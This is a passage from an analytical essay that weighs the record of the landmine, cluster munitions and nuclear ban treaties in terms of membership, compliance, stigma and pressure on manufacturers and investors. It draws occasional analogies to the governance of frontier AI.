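Egypt, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, yet none of these former producers is on the list. This is a large change, but it is measured in states, so it is weak evidence about companies' own decisions. Manufacturers in Belgium and Italy stopped because the law left them no choice. Most arms companies also lost little by giving up a three-dollar product. Armed groups now build their own mines from improvised materials, which pressure on industry cannot prevent. By November 2026, Human Rights Watch was attributing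 part of the rise in casualties to new production and acquisition as well as new use.

The treaty exists because of landmine casualties, although they are not one of the four tests. A common estimate in the mid-1990s was 26,000 victims a year. The Monitor recorded 6,279 in 2024 and about 10% more in 2025, when at least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The true fall may be smaller than it looks, because the early figure was a rough estimate and the later ones include only cases that researchers could record. ScheerPost's *truly barbaric number of people killed or maimed by landmines* (2025) reports a total of 165,724 from 1999 to the end of 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was worse than an average year under the treaty.

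Half the world's casualties in 2025 occurred in two states that never joined the ban, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). In Syria, many victims were people returning home after the war to land that was already contaminated. The Monitor's total also includes injuries from unexploded shells and other leftover weapons. Factory-made anti-personnel mines, the kind armies stockpiled, caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total but three times as many as in 2020.

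The treaty has done little so far to solve the problem of mines already in the ground. At least 65 states and other areas have known or suspected minefields, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and the amount of land that states cleared or declared safe fell in 2025.

### United States policy, 1992 to 2024

The United States is the best-documented outsider. It owned mines, had factories to make more, refused to sign, and then fought several wars. Its policy changed under almost every president:

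| Year | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Suspends exports |
| 1994 | President Clinton calls for the eventual elimination of mines |
| 1997 | Refuses to sign the treaty without its exceptions |
| 1998 | Aims to join by 2006 if it can find substitutes |
| 2004 | Drops the aim of joining, but promises to stop using mines without self-destruct timers after 2010 |
| 2014 | Ends production and purchases, and limits use to Korea |
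| 2020 | Allows self-destructing mines outside Korea again |
| 2022 | Restores the limit to Korea and the aim of eventually joining |
| 2024 | Announces two transfers of mines to Ukraine |

US conduct changed less than US policy. Between the treaty's adoption and 2024, the United States used mines in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. It made no new mines and gave more money than any other country to clear mines in other countries. Until late 2024, it behaved much as it would have as a member, except that membership would also have required it to destroy its stockpile.

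Not all of this is due to the treaty, because American policy also helped to create the norm against exports. The United States suspended landmine exports five years before the treaty, in the same month that the ICBL was founded. In 1993 the General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution that called on other states to do the same (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2017).

The case is stronger for use. American forces scattered mines in Iraq and Kuwait during the 1991 Gulf War. There is no record that they used any when they invaded Iraq in 2003, though they faced the same army in the same region. This does not prove that the treaty restrained them, because they were mostly advancing or patrolling, and mines hinder an army that has to move through the area later. But the treaty did create a practical reason not to use mines, since many of their allies were members whose soldiers could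 not lawfully help to lay them.

The exceptions the United States claimed also became narrower. In 1997 it wanted to keep mines for use in Korea and, anywhere, as part of mixed weapons. From 2004 it defended only mines that deactivate themselves, though it allowed itself a few more years to use the others, and by 2014 it defended only their use in Korea. Bower's idea of rhetorical entrapment fits this narrowing fairly well but the 2020 reversal badly. The United States had never joined the treaty, so the president could loosen the policy without having to withdraw.

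The norm faced its hardest test when mines would help a partner at war. In November and December 2024, with Russian forces advancing in eastern Ukraine, the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. This ended a 32-year moratorium on such transfers, only two years after the administration had committed the United States to joining the treaty one day. Ukraine was a treaty member, so the transfers also involved it in a breach of its own obligations. American officials stressed that the mines would become inert when their batteries ran down, which suggests that they still felt some pressure from the norm, though not enough to stop the shipments. The United States gave up its restraint on transfers when Ukraine was under military pressure. American forces still used no mines themselves, but no American unit was in a position where it needed them.

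### Were mines too marginal to prove anything?

If realists are right that states gave up a weapon they barely needed, the treaty is weak evidence about technologies that governments value highly, such as frontier AI.

Good evidence besides the 1996 Red Cross study supports their view. Belgium had banned mines in 1995, and other governments had suspended exports or use before Canada issued its challenge. For many of these states, the treaty made an existing decision permanent. The weapon was cheap, and few signatories in Western Europe expected an invasion.

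But the Red Cross had been campaigning for a ban for two years when it published its study, so it was not a neutral assessor. More than 100 governments had thought mines worth storing, some in the millions. The United States gave up the chance to shape a popular treaty rather than lose its minefields in Korea. Russia has used mines extensively since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which shows that they matter in that war. Mines are most useful to a state that has to hold ground against a stronger army. Few members expected to do that in 1997, but several near Russia have since withdrawn because they now think they might have to.

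Price's account complicates the criticism further, because campaigners helped to determine what counted as marginal. An officer asked whether mines are useful will usually say yes, but may well also say yes if asked whether the army could manage without them. Campaigners made governments answer the second question, which led some to find that they needed mines less than they had assumed. The low military value of mines in 1997 was therefore partly a result of the campaign, though it is impossible to say how much.

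A comparison within the Monitor's own figures is more informative than the arguments about 1997. Armed groups recently laid mines in ten member states: Colombia, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo. Fighting an enemy that uses mines should push a government to break the ban if it joined only because the promise was easy to keep. Yet the latest report does not list any of the ten governments as users. Myanmar's army, which is outside the treaty, does find mines useful against insurgents and lays them widely. Other differences could explain part of the contrast, including how much the armies depend on foreign aid and how well researchers can observe remote fighting.

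## Defining the banned weapon and pressing its makers: the cluster munitions ban

The main dispute in the talks on cluster munitions was over the definition, because several governments hoped to keep their own weapons by having them classed as a safer type. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. The submunitions endanger anyone in that area during the attack, and 5% to 40% of them fail to explode on landing, according to Petrova (2025) in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*. These duds then act much like landmines.

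Campaigners also targeted the arms industry more than they had with mines, asking banks and pension funds to stop financing manufacturers, including those whose governments had refused to join the treaty. This relied on stigma, the social penalty for using, making or financing something widely regarded as illegitimate.

### From Oslo to Dublin

Governments first took the problem to the CCW, the consensus forum that had failed to ban landmines. In 2003 they agreed on a protocol about unexploded weapons left after a war, but it did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. In July and August 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon on a large scale. That autumn about 30 states asked the CCW to start negotiations, but its members could not agree. On 17 November Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold its own conference.

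In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the 46, according to Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008). The wording made it easier for them to sign, since each could still argue that its own weapons did not cause unacceptable harm.

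Norway led the Oslo Process with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Attendance grew to 68 states in Lima in May 2007 and 138 in Vienna in December. Most states at the first meeting were developed countries. Many that joined later had unexploded submunitions on their own land, and some had never joined the CCW. These later participants cared more about the weapon's effects on civilians than about its military value.

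The United States stayed out of the Oslo talks, but they changed its position in the CCW. In June 2007 its delegation told journalists that it now supported CCW negotiations on reducing civilian casualties, though not a ban. That November the CCW agreed to "negotiate a proposal" and set aside seven weeks for it in 2008. Borrie reports a suspicion that Washington wanted to stop its allies from joining the Oslo treaty. If so, it failed, because CCW members could not agree on a text in 2008 either.

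As with landmines, governments had to endorse a declaration, this time in Wellington in February 2008, before they could take full part in the final talks. Those talks lasted less than two weeks, and 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May. Ratification by any 30 states would bring it into force. The thirtieth state ratified in February 2010, and the treaty took effect on 1 August.

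Cluster munitions are a harder test than landmines of whether states will give up weapons they value because, as Petrova points out, armies thought them more useful and the humanitarian problem was smaller. Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had strongly supported the landmine ban, but they opposed a comprehensive ban on cluster munitions until the very end. They wanted to prohibit only old models that left many duds. Yet they ratified a treaty that covered every cluster munition they owned, including recent purchases. Petrova attributes this to rhetorical entrapment, meaning that once these states had accepted that the issue was harm to civilians, they could not convincingly justify exempting their own stocks. A realist could reply that rich states had guided weapons to use instead, but these states already knew about the alternatives when they argued for keeping their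 cluster munitions.

### What Article 2 bans

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) starts with a broad definition. A cluster munition is any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2 then excludes weapons that release flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce only electrical or electronic effects, and those designed exclusively for air defence. One further exclusion covers weapons that explode on the ground, but a weapon qualifies only if it has all five of these features:

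- *It contains fewer than ten submunitions.* This limits both the area that one shell can hit and the number of duds it can leave.
- *Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.* Armies pack much smaller bomblets into shells by the dozen, and a child can easily pick one up.
- *Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.* It carries a sensor that looks for something like a vehicle. An ordinary bomblet explodes wherever it lands.
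- *Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.* This is a device, separate from the main fuze, that blows up the submunition if the main fuze fails.
- *Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.* If the self-destruction mechanism fails too, an essential component such as a battery runs down for good, and the submunition can no longer work.

France's Ogre artillery shell shows how strict the test is. It scattered 63 submunitions, far too many to pass, over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Each had a self-destruct device but weighed only 244 grams, about a sixteenth of the minimum. France withdrew the Ogre in connection with signing the treaty, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009). By contrast, the German SMArt 155 shell, which releases two large submunitions with sensors, is legal under the treaty. The American CBU-97 bomb also uses sensors, but it is banned because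 it releases ten canisters that eject 40 small warheads between them.

The exclusion also suited several allies of the United States that owned sensor-fuzed weapons or wanted to buy them, and worried that the treaty would ban them. As with anti-vehicle mines in 1997, the states that wrote the ban exempted some of their own equipment, though much less than the owners of older cluster munitions had asked for.

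### Why states refused a maximum failure rate

Some governments proposed a simpler rule, under which an army could keep any cluster munition if fewer than 1% of its submunitions failed. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*, Germany wanted to count only "dangerous duds", meaning those with the fuze armed. A weapon could then meet the standard even if it left a field full of unexploded submunitions.

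The best candidate for an exemption was the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that Israel had used in Lebanon. Its supporters claimed a failure rate of 1–2%. *M85* (2007), by researchers from Norwegian People's Aid and Norway's defence research establishment and a British bomb disposal expert, compared Norwegian test results with what survey teams had found in Lebanon. It concluded that about 10% of the bomblets had failed in combat. The researchers presented the study in Vienna, where it made a strong impression on delegates.

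Even a true failure rate of 1% would leave many duds, because each attack releases so many submunitions. British forces fired about 2,000 shells containing a total of about 100,000 M85 bomblets at Basra in 2003. A 1% failure rate would have left 1,000 duds, and a 10% rate would have left 10,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) estimates that a 1% rate would still have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. It also compares two versions of the same American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. At a 10% failure rate, 500 of the first would leave 50 duds and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

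A failure rate also does not measure the harm done by submunitions that work. If a shell scatters submunitions across a village and every one explodes, its failure rate is zero. Campaigners stressed the harm done during attacks partly because better fuzes could not prevent it.

Drafting the ban first and the exceptions later helped them. The Oslo declaration promised to ban only munitions that caused unacceptable harm, which left room to argue about which ones did. The core group's draft for Vienna dropped "unacceptable harm" from the definition, so it covered all cluster munitions unless a government could justify an exception. France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain tried to use the Red Cross's own language to argue that accurate and reliable weapons should be acceptable. The Red Cross objected that it had been describing what was wrong with nearly all existing models, not offering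 a standard for exemptions. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired this part of the talks, ended the meeting with only one place in the text for further exclusions. Price described the same shift in the burden of proof for mines, but here the organisers built it into the draft.

States therefore started from the weapon's effects on civilians but defined it by a list of physical features. That makes the rule easier to apply, since anyone with a sample can count and weigh the submunitions, while a failure rate depends on who tested them and on what kind of ground. Anyone who defines a dangerous AI model faces a similar choice. The list was also easy to copy. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats the five features almost word for word, and the German arms company Rheinmetall reproduces them in its governance document *Convention on cluster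 munitions*.

### Article 21 and fighting beside the United States

Article 1 of the treaty forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. A strict reading could make a Dutch pilot a criminal for refuelling an American bomber carrying cluster bombs, or a British officer a criminal for helping to plan its mission. The risk was real because the United States had used the weapon alongside allies in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Washington pressed its allies about joint operations and its bases on their territory. Borrie describes this as virtually the last issue delegates settled in Dublin.

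The compromise is in Article 21, whose third paragraph lets members, their soldiers and their nationals take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not make, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control". The last condition leaves a gap, because in a joint headquarters the choice rarely belongs to one country.

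The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group, sharply criticised the article. But its second paragraph requires each member to tell non-member states about its obligations, promote the treaty's norms and make its "best efforts" to discourage those states from using cluster munitions. American allies that joined the treaty therefore took on a legal duty to lobby the United States against using them.

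The concession in Article 21 probably kept some American allies in the treaty, but nobody can say how many. As of 2026, 23 of NATO's 32 members belong to it. Most of them would have found it hard to join if joining had endangered operations with American forces, and they could not have added an exception when they ratified because the treaty allows no reservations. But the Mine Ban Treaty has no equivalent article, and every NATO member except the United States belonged to it before the recent withdrawals. Canada dealt with the problem under that treaty by issuing its own declaration. Allied air forces and artillery used cluster munitions in coalition wars much more than mines, so the negotiators in Dublin had more reason to worry about joint operations.

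### Investors, Textron and the limits of stigma

The treaty does not mention investment. Campaigners argue that anyone who finances a manufacturer is assisting production, which Article 1 prohibits. Member states disagree about this. Belgium banned such investments in 2007, before the treaty existed, and Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands later restricted them too. By 2018, 48 financial institutions had comprehensive policies against investing in the makers of cluster munitions, according to Petrova, and another 62 had policies with loopholes.

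An exclusion seldom deprives a large company of money, because other investors can buy the shares. It works more by making the company explain an unpopular product to shareholders, journalists and its other customers. If the product is a small part of its business, the company may decide that the profit is not worth the trouble.

Textron, the American conglomerate behind Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, is the best-known case. It made the CBU-97 and a guided version, the CBU-105, and marketed both as leaving very few duds. They still failed the Article 2 test, and Norway's government pension fund sold its Textron shares and excluded the company in 2009. Textron kept making the weapon for seven more years. In August 2016 it announced that it would stop, ending the last known production of cluster munitions in the United States.

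Textron explained that orders had fallen and that the political climate made it hard to get Washington's approval for foreign sales. The US Air Force had stopped buying the weapon years before, so the company depended on foreign customers. One of them, Saudi Arabia, had used the weapon in Yemen, where investigators found unexploded warheads. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a ban on them.

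The treaty deserves part of the credit, but less than campaigners sometimes claim. Despite investors' exclusions, Textron kept making the weapon while it had customers and stopped when sales dried up. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia was a member of the treaty. The treaty probably contributed indirectly. It had helped make the weapon notorious, so civilian deaths in Yemen became an argument against exporting it as well as against the war. Without the treaty, the Air Force's lack of interest might still have closed the factory, perhaps somewhat later.

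Singapore Technologies Engineering gives slightly better evidence, because it had no comparable scandal. In 2015 the company told campaigners that it no longer designed, made or sold cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. Stigma changed what the company was willing to sell but not the position of Singapore's government, which also has not joined the treaty and has kept the right to produce these weapons.

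### Ukraine

Russia has used cluster munitions extensively since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Neither country is a party to the treaty. Russia's use shows little about stigma except that it did not restrain a government already ignoring much more serious criticism. The conduct of the United States and its European allies is more informative, since they had something to lose by being inconsistent.

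On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with submunitions, because Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. It made at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. American officials argued that no more than 2.35% of the submunitions would fail to explode, a far lower rate than Russia's. The Oslo negotiators had rejected this argument. The rate also exceeded the 1% limit that American law set for exports, so the president had to waive it. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them. The stigma made the decision embarrassing and brought some conditions, but it did not stop the shipments.

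Members objected only verbally. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, noted that the treaty committed his country to discouraging the use of cluster munitions. Canada, New Zealand and Spain said they opposed it. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, defended his country's membership but said it could not block the United States. None of these governments made its support for Ukraine depend on the issue. Some of the shells apparently passed through Germany. Article 21 allows military cooperation with a non-member but bars members from transferring the weapon themselves, and governments disagree about whether letting an ally's shells cross their territory counts as a transfer.

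The muted response did harm outside Europe. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), for which Harvard researchers interviewed 14 campaigners, reports that some European states are more tolerant of arms transfers to Ukraine than to other places, and that parts of the Global South see this as hypocrisy. A norm that depends on criticism is weaker if its supporters criticise only their opponents.

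A more recent plan would involve a member more directly in the transfers. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from stocks in Türkiye, through private companies in Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a member, as Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) points out, and Article 9 obliges it to penalise prohibited activity by people under its jurisdiction. If Bulgaria lets the shipment through, that could set a precedent for other members with arms brokers.

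Researchers recorded 1,063 casualties from cluster munitions worldwide in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. The global total was nearly 240% higher than the year before, according to MAG (2026).

### The record by 2026

The evidence for the four tests comes mainly from the *Cluster Munition Monitor*, which the Cluster Munition Coalition publishes every year. Like its landmine counterpart, it relies on researchers who support the ban.

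The treaty passes on membership, but less convincingly than the landmine ban. It has 112 members, 50 fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty, and another 12 states have signed without ratifying. Only three states have joined since the start of 2023, most recently Vanuatu, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first to leave. Support is particularly weak in South-East Asia, even though the region has some of the world's worst contamination. By 2024, only three of the ten states then in ASEAN, the regional association, had signed or joined.

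Members have complied almost fully with the ban. The 42 members that declared stockpiles have destroyed all of them, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such record. Researchers have confirmed no use, production or transfer by any state after it joined, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Cluster munitions were used in the north of Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but nobody has established who used them. Some of the destroyed weapons were near the end of their service lives, as with mines, but others were not, and most owners had argued for keeping them. Few members have fought a major war since joining, though, so the rule has rarely been hard to follow.

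States outside the treaty have behaved inconsistently. The United States has fought several wars since 2003 but has used cluster munitions only once in that time, in Yemen in 2009, and it never acknowledged doing so. Weeks after the Dublin conference, it promised that from 2019 it would not use any with a failure rate above 1%, but it abandoned the promise in 2017, before it took effect. Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania have promised not to use theirs outside their own territory, which limits them but still allows use in a war at home, the kind they most expect. But Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran and Thailand used them in short conflicts with other states, where a functioning norm might have been expected to restrain them.

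Votes at the UN show the same split. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the annual resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time. Governments outside the treaty also invoke the stigma when they are the victims. UN News (2025) reported that Israel accused Iran of a cluster munition attack in June 2025, and a Cambodian official condemned Thailand's use of the weapons as a violation of international law, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026).

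The treaty earns a partial pass for its effect on makers and financiers, but its gains are proving easy to reverse. Eighteen countries have stopped production, but all except Argentina are members, so their companies were legally required to stop. Another 18 still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and the latest *Monitor* found new production in nine of them, including Poland and Romania. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense. The American military can therefore buy new ones even though Textron no longer makes them.

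## Banning a weapon no possessor will give up: the nuclear ban treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined the Nuclear Ban Treaty. The landmine and cluster munitions bans also went ahead without the leading military powers, but some states that owned those weapons, such as France and Britain, joined and destroyed them. Governments that refuse to join the nuclear ban believe that nuclear weapons deter invasion or nuclear attack and that nothing else could replace them.

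The treaty's supporters expected this refusal. They hoped that if most of the world outlawed nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states would find their arsenals increasingly difficult to keep.

### Three conferences and a vote

Diplomats had long discussed nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence and the balance between rival arsenals. In 2010 the Red Cross urged governments to end the nuclear era. That year, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, Switzerland and Norway secured a sentence expressing "deep concern" about the weapons' humanitarian consequences in the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. The NPT, in force since 1970, commits its members to negotiate towards disarmament and bars all of them from acquiring nuclear weapons except the five it recognises as nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia,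 China, France and the United Kingdom.

Three conferences developed the humanitarian case. Norway hosted 127 states in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico hosted 146 in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria hosted 158 in Vienna that December. Doctors, scientists and relief agencies described what a single detonation would do, and the Oslo meeting concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and the United Kingdom went to Vienna.

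In Vienna, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but no global treaty banned nuclear ones. Austria invited other governments to join the promise, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 eventually did. The pledge did not specify what kind of treaty should fill the gap, so a government could endorse it before deciding what kind it would support.

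Supporters then chose the UN General Assembly as their forum because a majority there can start negotiations and no state has a veto, whereas the Conference on Disarmament and the NPT reviews both work by consensus. A committee of the Assembly approved talks in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on 23 December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

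Opposition to the treaty among the nuclear-armed states hardened over time. In the October vote, China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favour, although none of the four joined the negotiations. By 2025, all nine nuclear-armed states were voting against the Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a research project managed by Norwegian People's Aid and funded by the Austrian government.

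Negotiators finished the treaty in about four weeks of meetings in 2017. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2022) records that on 7 July, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. Any 50 states could bring it into force by ratifying it. Honduras became the fiftieth to do so on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

Members of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, own or transfer nuclear weapons. They also promise not to use or threaten to use them, host another state's weapons, or assist or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids.

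### Pressure on allies

On the day of the vote, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they would never join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had helped keep the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban did not address the threats that made deterrence necessary.

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the committee vote, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper in which it asked them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks that followed. The paper listed activities that a ban could disrupt, including joint nuclear planning, training for allied aircrews and visits by ships that can carry nuclear weapons. The United States also warned that a ban could affect states that never joined, perhaps even before it entered into force. Nearly all NATO members voted against negotiations. The Netherlands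 abstained and, because its parliament insisted, became the only NATO member to attend the talks.

The paper is useful evidence because the United States wrote it for allies, not the public. A government that thought the treaty purely symbolic would have had little reason to ask them to vote "no" rather than abstain. But most of the damage the paper described would occur only if allies joined the treaty or changed their policies, which the lobbying was meant to prevent.

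US pressure also worked on allies in Asia. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that the United States pressed Japan to stay out of both the negotiations and the treaty. The Japanese delegation came to the opening session, criticised the project and left. Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the treaty in July 2017, but the US defence secretary reportedly warned that signing would harm military cooperation, and in 2019 Sweden decided not to sign. The United States had less influence over states that did not depend on its protection. In October 2020 it wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw, but none did.

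Thirty-three states have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for protection, an arrangement called a nuclear umbrella. They are 29 NATO members, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Russia's ally Belarus. The Cluster Munitions Convention has an article that lets members fight alongside states that use cluster munitions, but the Nuclear Ban Treaty has no equivalent. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor interprets the treaty as allowing a member to host an ally's bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, unless their mission is clearly nuclear. But a treaty member could not endorse nuclear deterrence or help plan for it, which NATO asks nearly all its members to do.

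### From prohibition to disarmament

Supporters rely on what Non-Proliferation eLearning calls norm-building by the "force of numbers", in which a majority of states stigmatises a weapon and so influences the rest. For nuclear weapons, the argument has four premises:

- *Prohibition builds stigma.* Once most states have outlawed nuclear weapons, people stop seeing them as a source of status and security and come to see them as they see chemical weapons.
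- *Stigma raises the political cost.* Voters in allied countries object to hosting the weapons or endorsing their use, and politicians respond.
- *Stigma raises the financial cost.* Banks and pension funds avoid the companies that make the weapons and their missiles.
- *Cost leads to disarmament.* As keeping an arsenal becomes more expensive and embarrassing, governments reduce it and eventually give it up.

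Even if stigma brings more criticism and expense, a government will keep its nuclear weapons as long as it thinks they are worth it. A government that believes its arsenal prevents the country's destruction will put up with a great deal of both.

The argument also depends on what rivals do. France has little reason to disarm under public pressure if Russia faces none, and campaigners can organise freely in Paris but not in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Supporters can reply that some steps do not require a rival to act at the same time. For instance, Belgium could ask the United States to remove its bombs from Belgian soil, and France would lose nothing. How allies behave is therefore a fairer early test of the treaty than how large arsenals are.

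### What surveys show about stigma

Baron and colleagues tested how firmly the Japanese public supports the ban. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,333 people, using quotas for age, gender and region to make the sample resemble the population. Everyone read a short description of the treaty and was randomly assigned to one of five groups. Four of the groups then read an argument against the treaty before saying whether Japan should join.

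| Group | People | Argument they read |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 260 | None |
| Security | 266 | The treaty might undermine American nuclear protection |
| Institutions | 271 | The treaty has no effective way to verify disarmament |
| Norms | 279 | The treaty might weaken the NPT |
| Social pressure | 257 | 74% of people like them oppose the treaty (an invented figure) |

In the baseline group, 75% wanted Japan to join, 17.7% did not and 7.3% were undecided. Support was between 72% and 75% in all five groups, and none of the differences from the baseline was statistically significant. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points between two of them, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it does rule out a collapse in support.

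Americans reacted very differently in a parallel experiment with 1,219 people, which Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) report in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. The arguments about security and institutions each cut support by nearly 20 percentage points. Another team reproduced the results from the same data and found that women initially supported the treaty more than men, but were also easier to persuade against it. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) point out that the survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and that its results might be different now.

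Arguments that reduced Americans' support for the ban hardly changed their existing dislike of nuclear weapons. People can dislike a weapon and still think their country needs it, so such stigma gives a government little reason to disarm.

Neither experiment shows that the treaty created the stigma. Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons goes back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2006, just after North Korea's first nuclear test and eleven years before the treaty, 80% of people in one Japanese poll wanted to keep the country's policy of not having or making nuclear weapons, or allowing them into the country. The treaty did give opponents of nuclear weapons something specific to ask of their government.

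The Japanese government has so far faced few political consequences for refusing to join the treaty. In the baseline group, 72% of those who supported the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted Japan to join, yet Japan was still voting against the treaty at the UN in 2025. Few people choose a party because of its position on a disarmament treaty, so a government can ignore a large majority on the question without losing many votes.

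Campaigners rely on public opinion to influence nuclear policy. Politicians do take some notice of it, but that helps campaigners only while the public is on their side, and it can also work against restraint. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and American and British government employees. They became more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a state without nuclear weapons when told that the public supported one.

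### Investors and allied governments

Fewer financial institutions now invest in or lend to the makers of nuclear weapons. A study by the Dutch peace organisation Pax and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) looked at 24 companies that supply five of the nine nuclear arsenals. It found that 260 institutions held significant investments in these companies or lent to them between January 2022 and August 2024, down from 287 in the previous year's study. The number has fallen every year since the treaty took effect.

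This is a drop of about 9% in a year, but in the number of institutions rather than the amount of money, and a few large investors can replace many small ones. The treaty is also not the only possible cause. Norway's government pension fund started excluding nuclear weapons makers in 2006, long before the treaty, and Norway has never joined it. No manufacturer comparable to Textron, which stopped making cluster bombs when foreign orders dwindled, has left the nuclear business. A company that makes submarine missiles usually sells them to its own government, which will pay whatever is needed to keep production going.

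Some governments without nuclear weapons are themselves investors. Germany owns nearly 11% of the aircraft maker Airbus, and Spain owns about 4%. Airbus has large stakes in the companies that make France's nuclear cruise missiles and maintain its submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The treaty does not mention financing, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that the treaty's ban on assistance covers controlling shareholdings and loans earmarked for nuclear weapons. In December 2025, however, the European Commission approved rules under which investments in defence companies, including those involved in nuclear weapons, can count as meeting environmental and social standards. This makes it easier for banks to resume lending to those companies.

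Allied governments have also become less engaged with the treaty and more involved in NATO's nuclear policy. Some sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but none of the 31 umbrella states that vote against the treaty attended the third, in March 2025. That October, 14 NATO members took part in the alliance's annual nuclear strike exercise, which involved about 70 aircraft. Open sources suggest that Finland, Norway and Sweden sent planes. Norway had hosted the first humanitarian conference in 2013, and Sweden had voted to adopt the treaty.

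American allies moved away from the treaty mainly because Russia's war against Ukraine made them feel less safe. The war also led Finland and Sweden to join NATO. In Japan, some politicians now want to loosen the rule against admitting nuclear weapons, in anticipation of a new American cruise missile, according to the campaigner Kawasaki (2026) in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*. These allies should have been easier to influence than the nuclear-armed states, because campaigners could reach their voters and parliaments.

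### Arsenals since 2017

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026, 144 fewer than a year before. The total fell only because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by 141 to 9,745. It has risen every year, by about 5% in total, since its low of 9,272 in 2017, the year states adopted the treaty. The Monitor supports the ban, but its warhead estimates draw on the Federation of American Scientists, an independent research group.

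China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all added warheads in 2025. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades.

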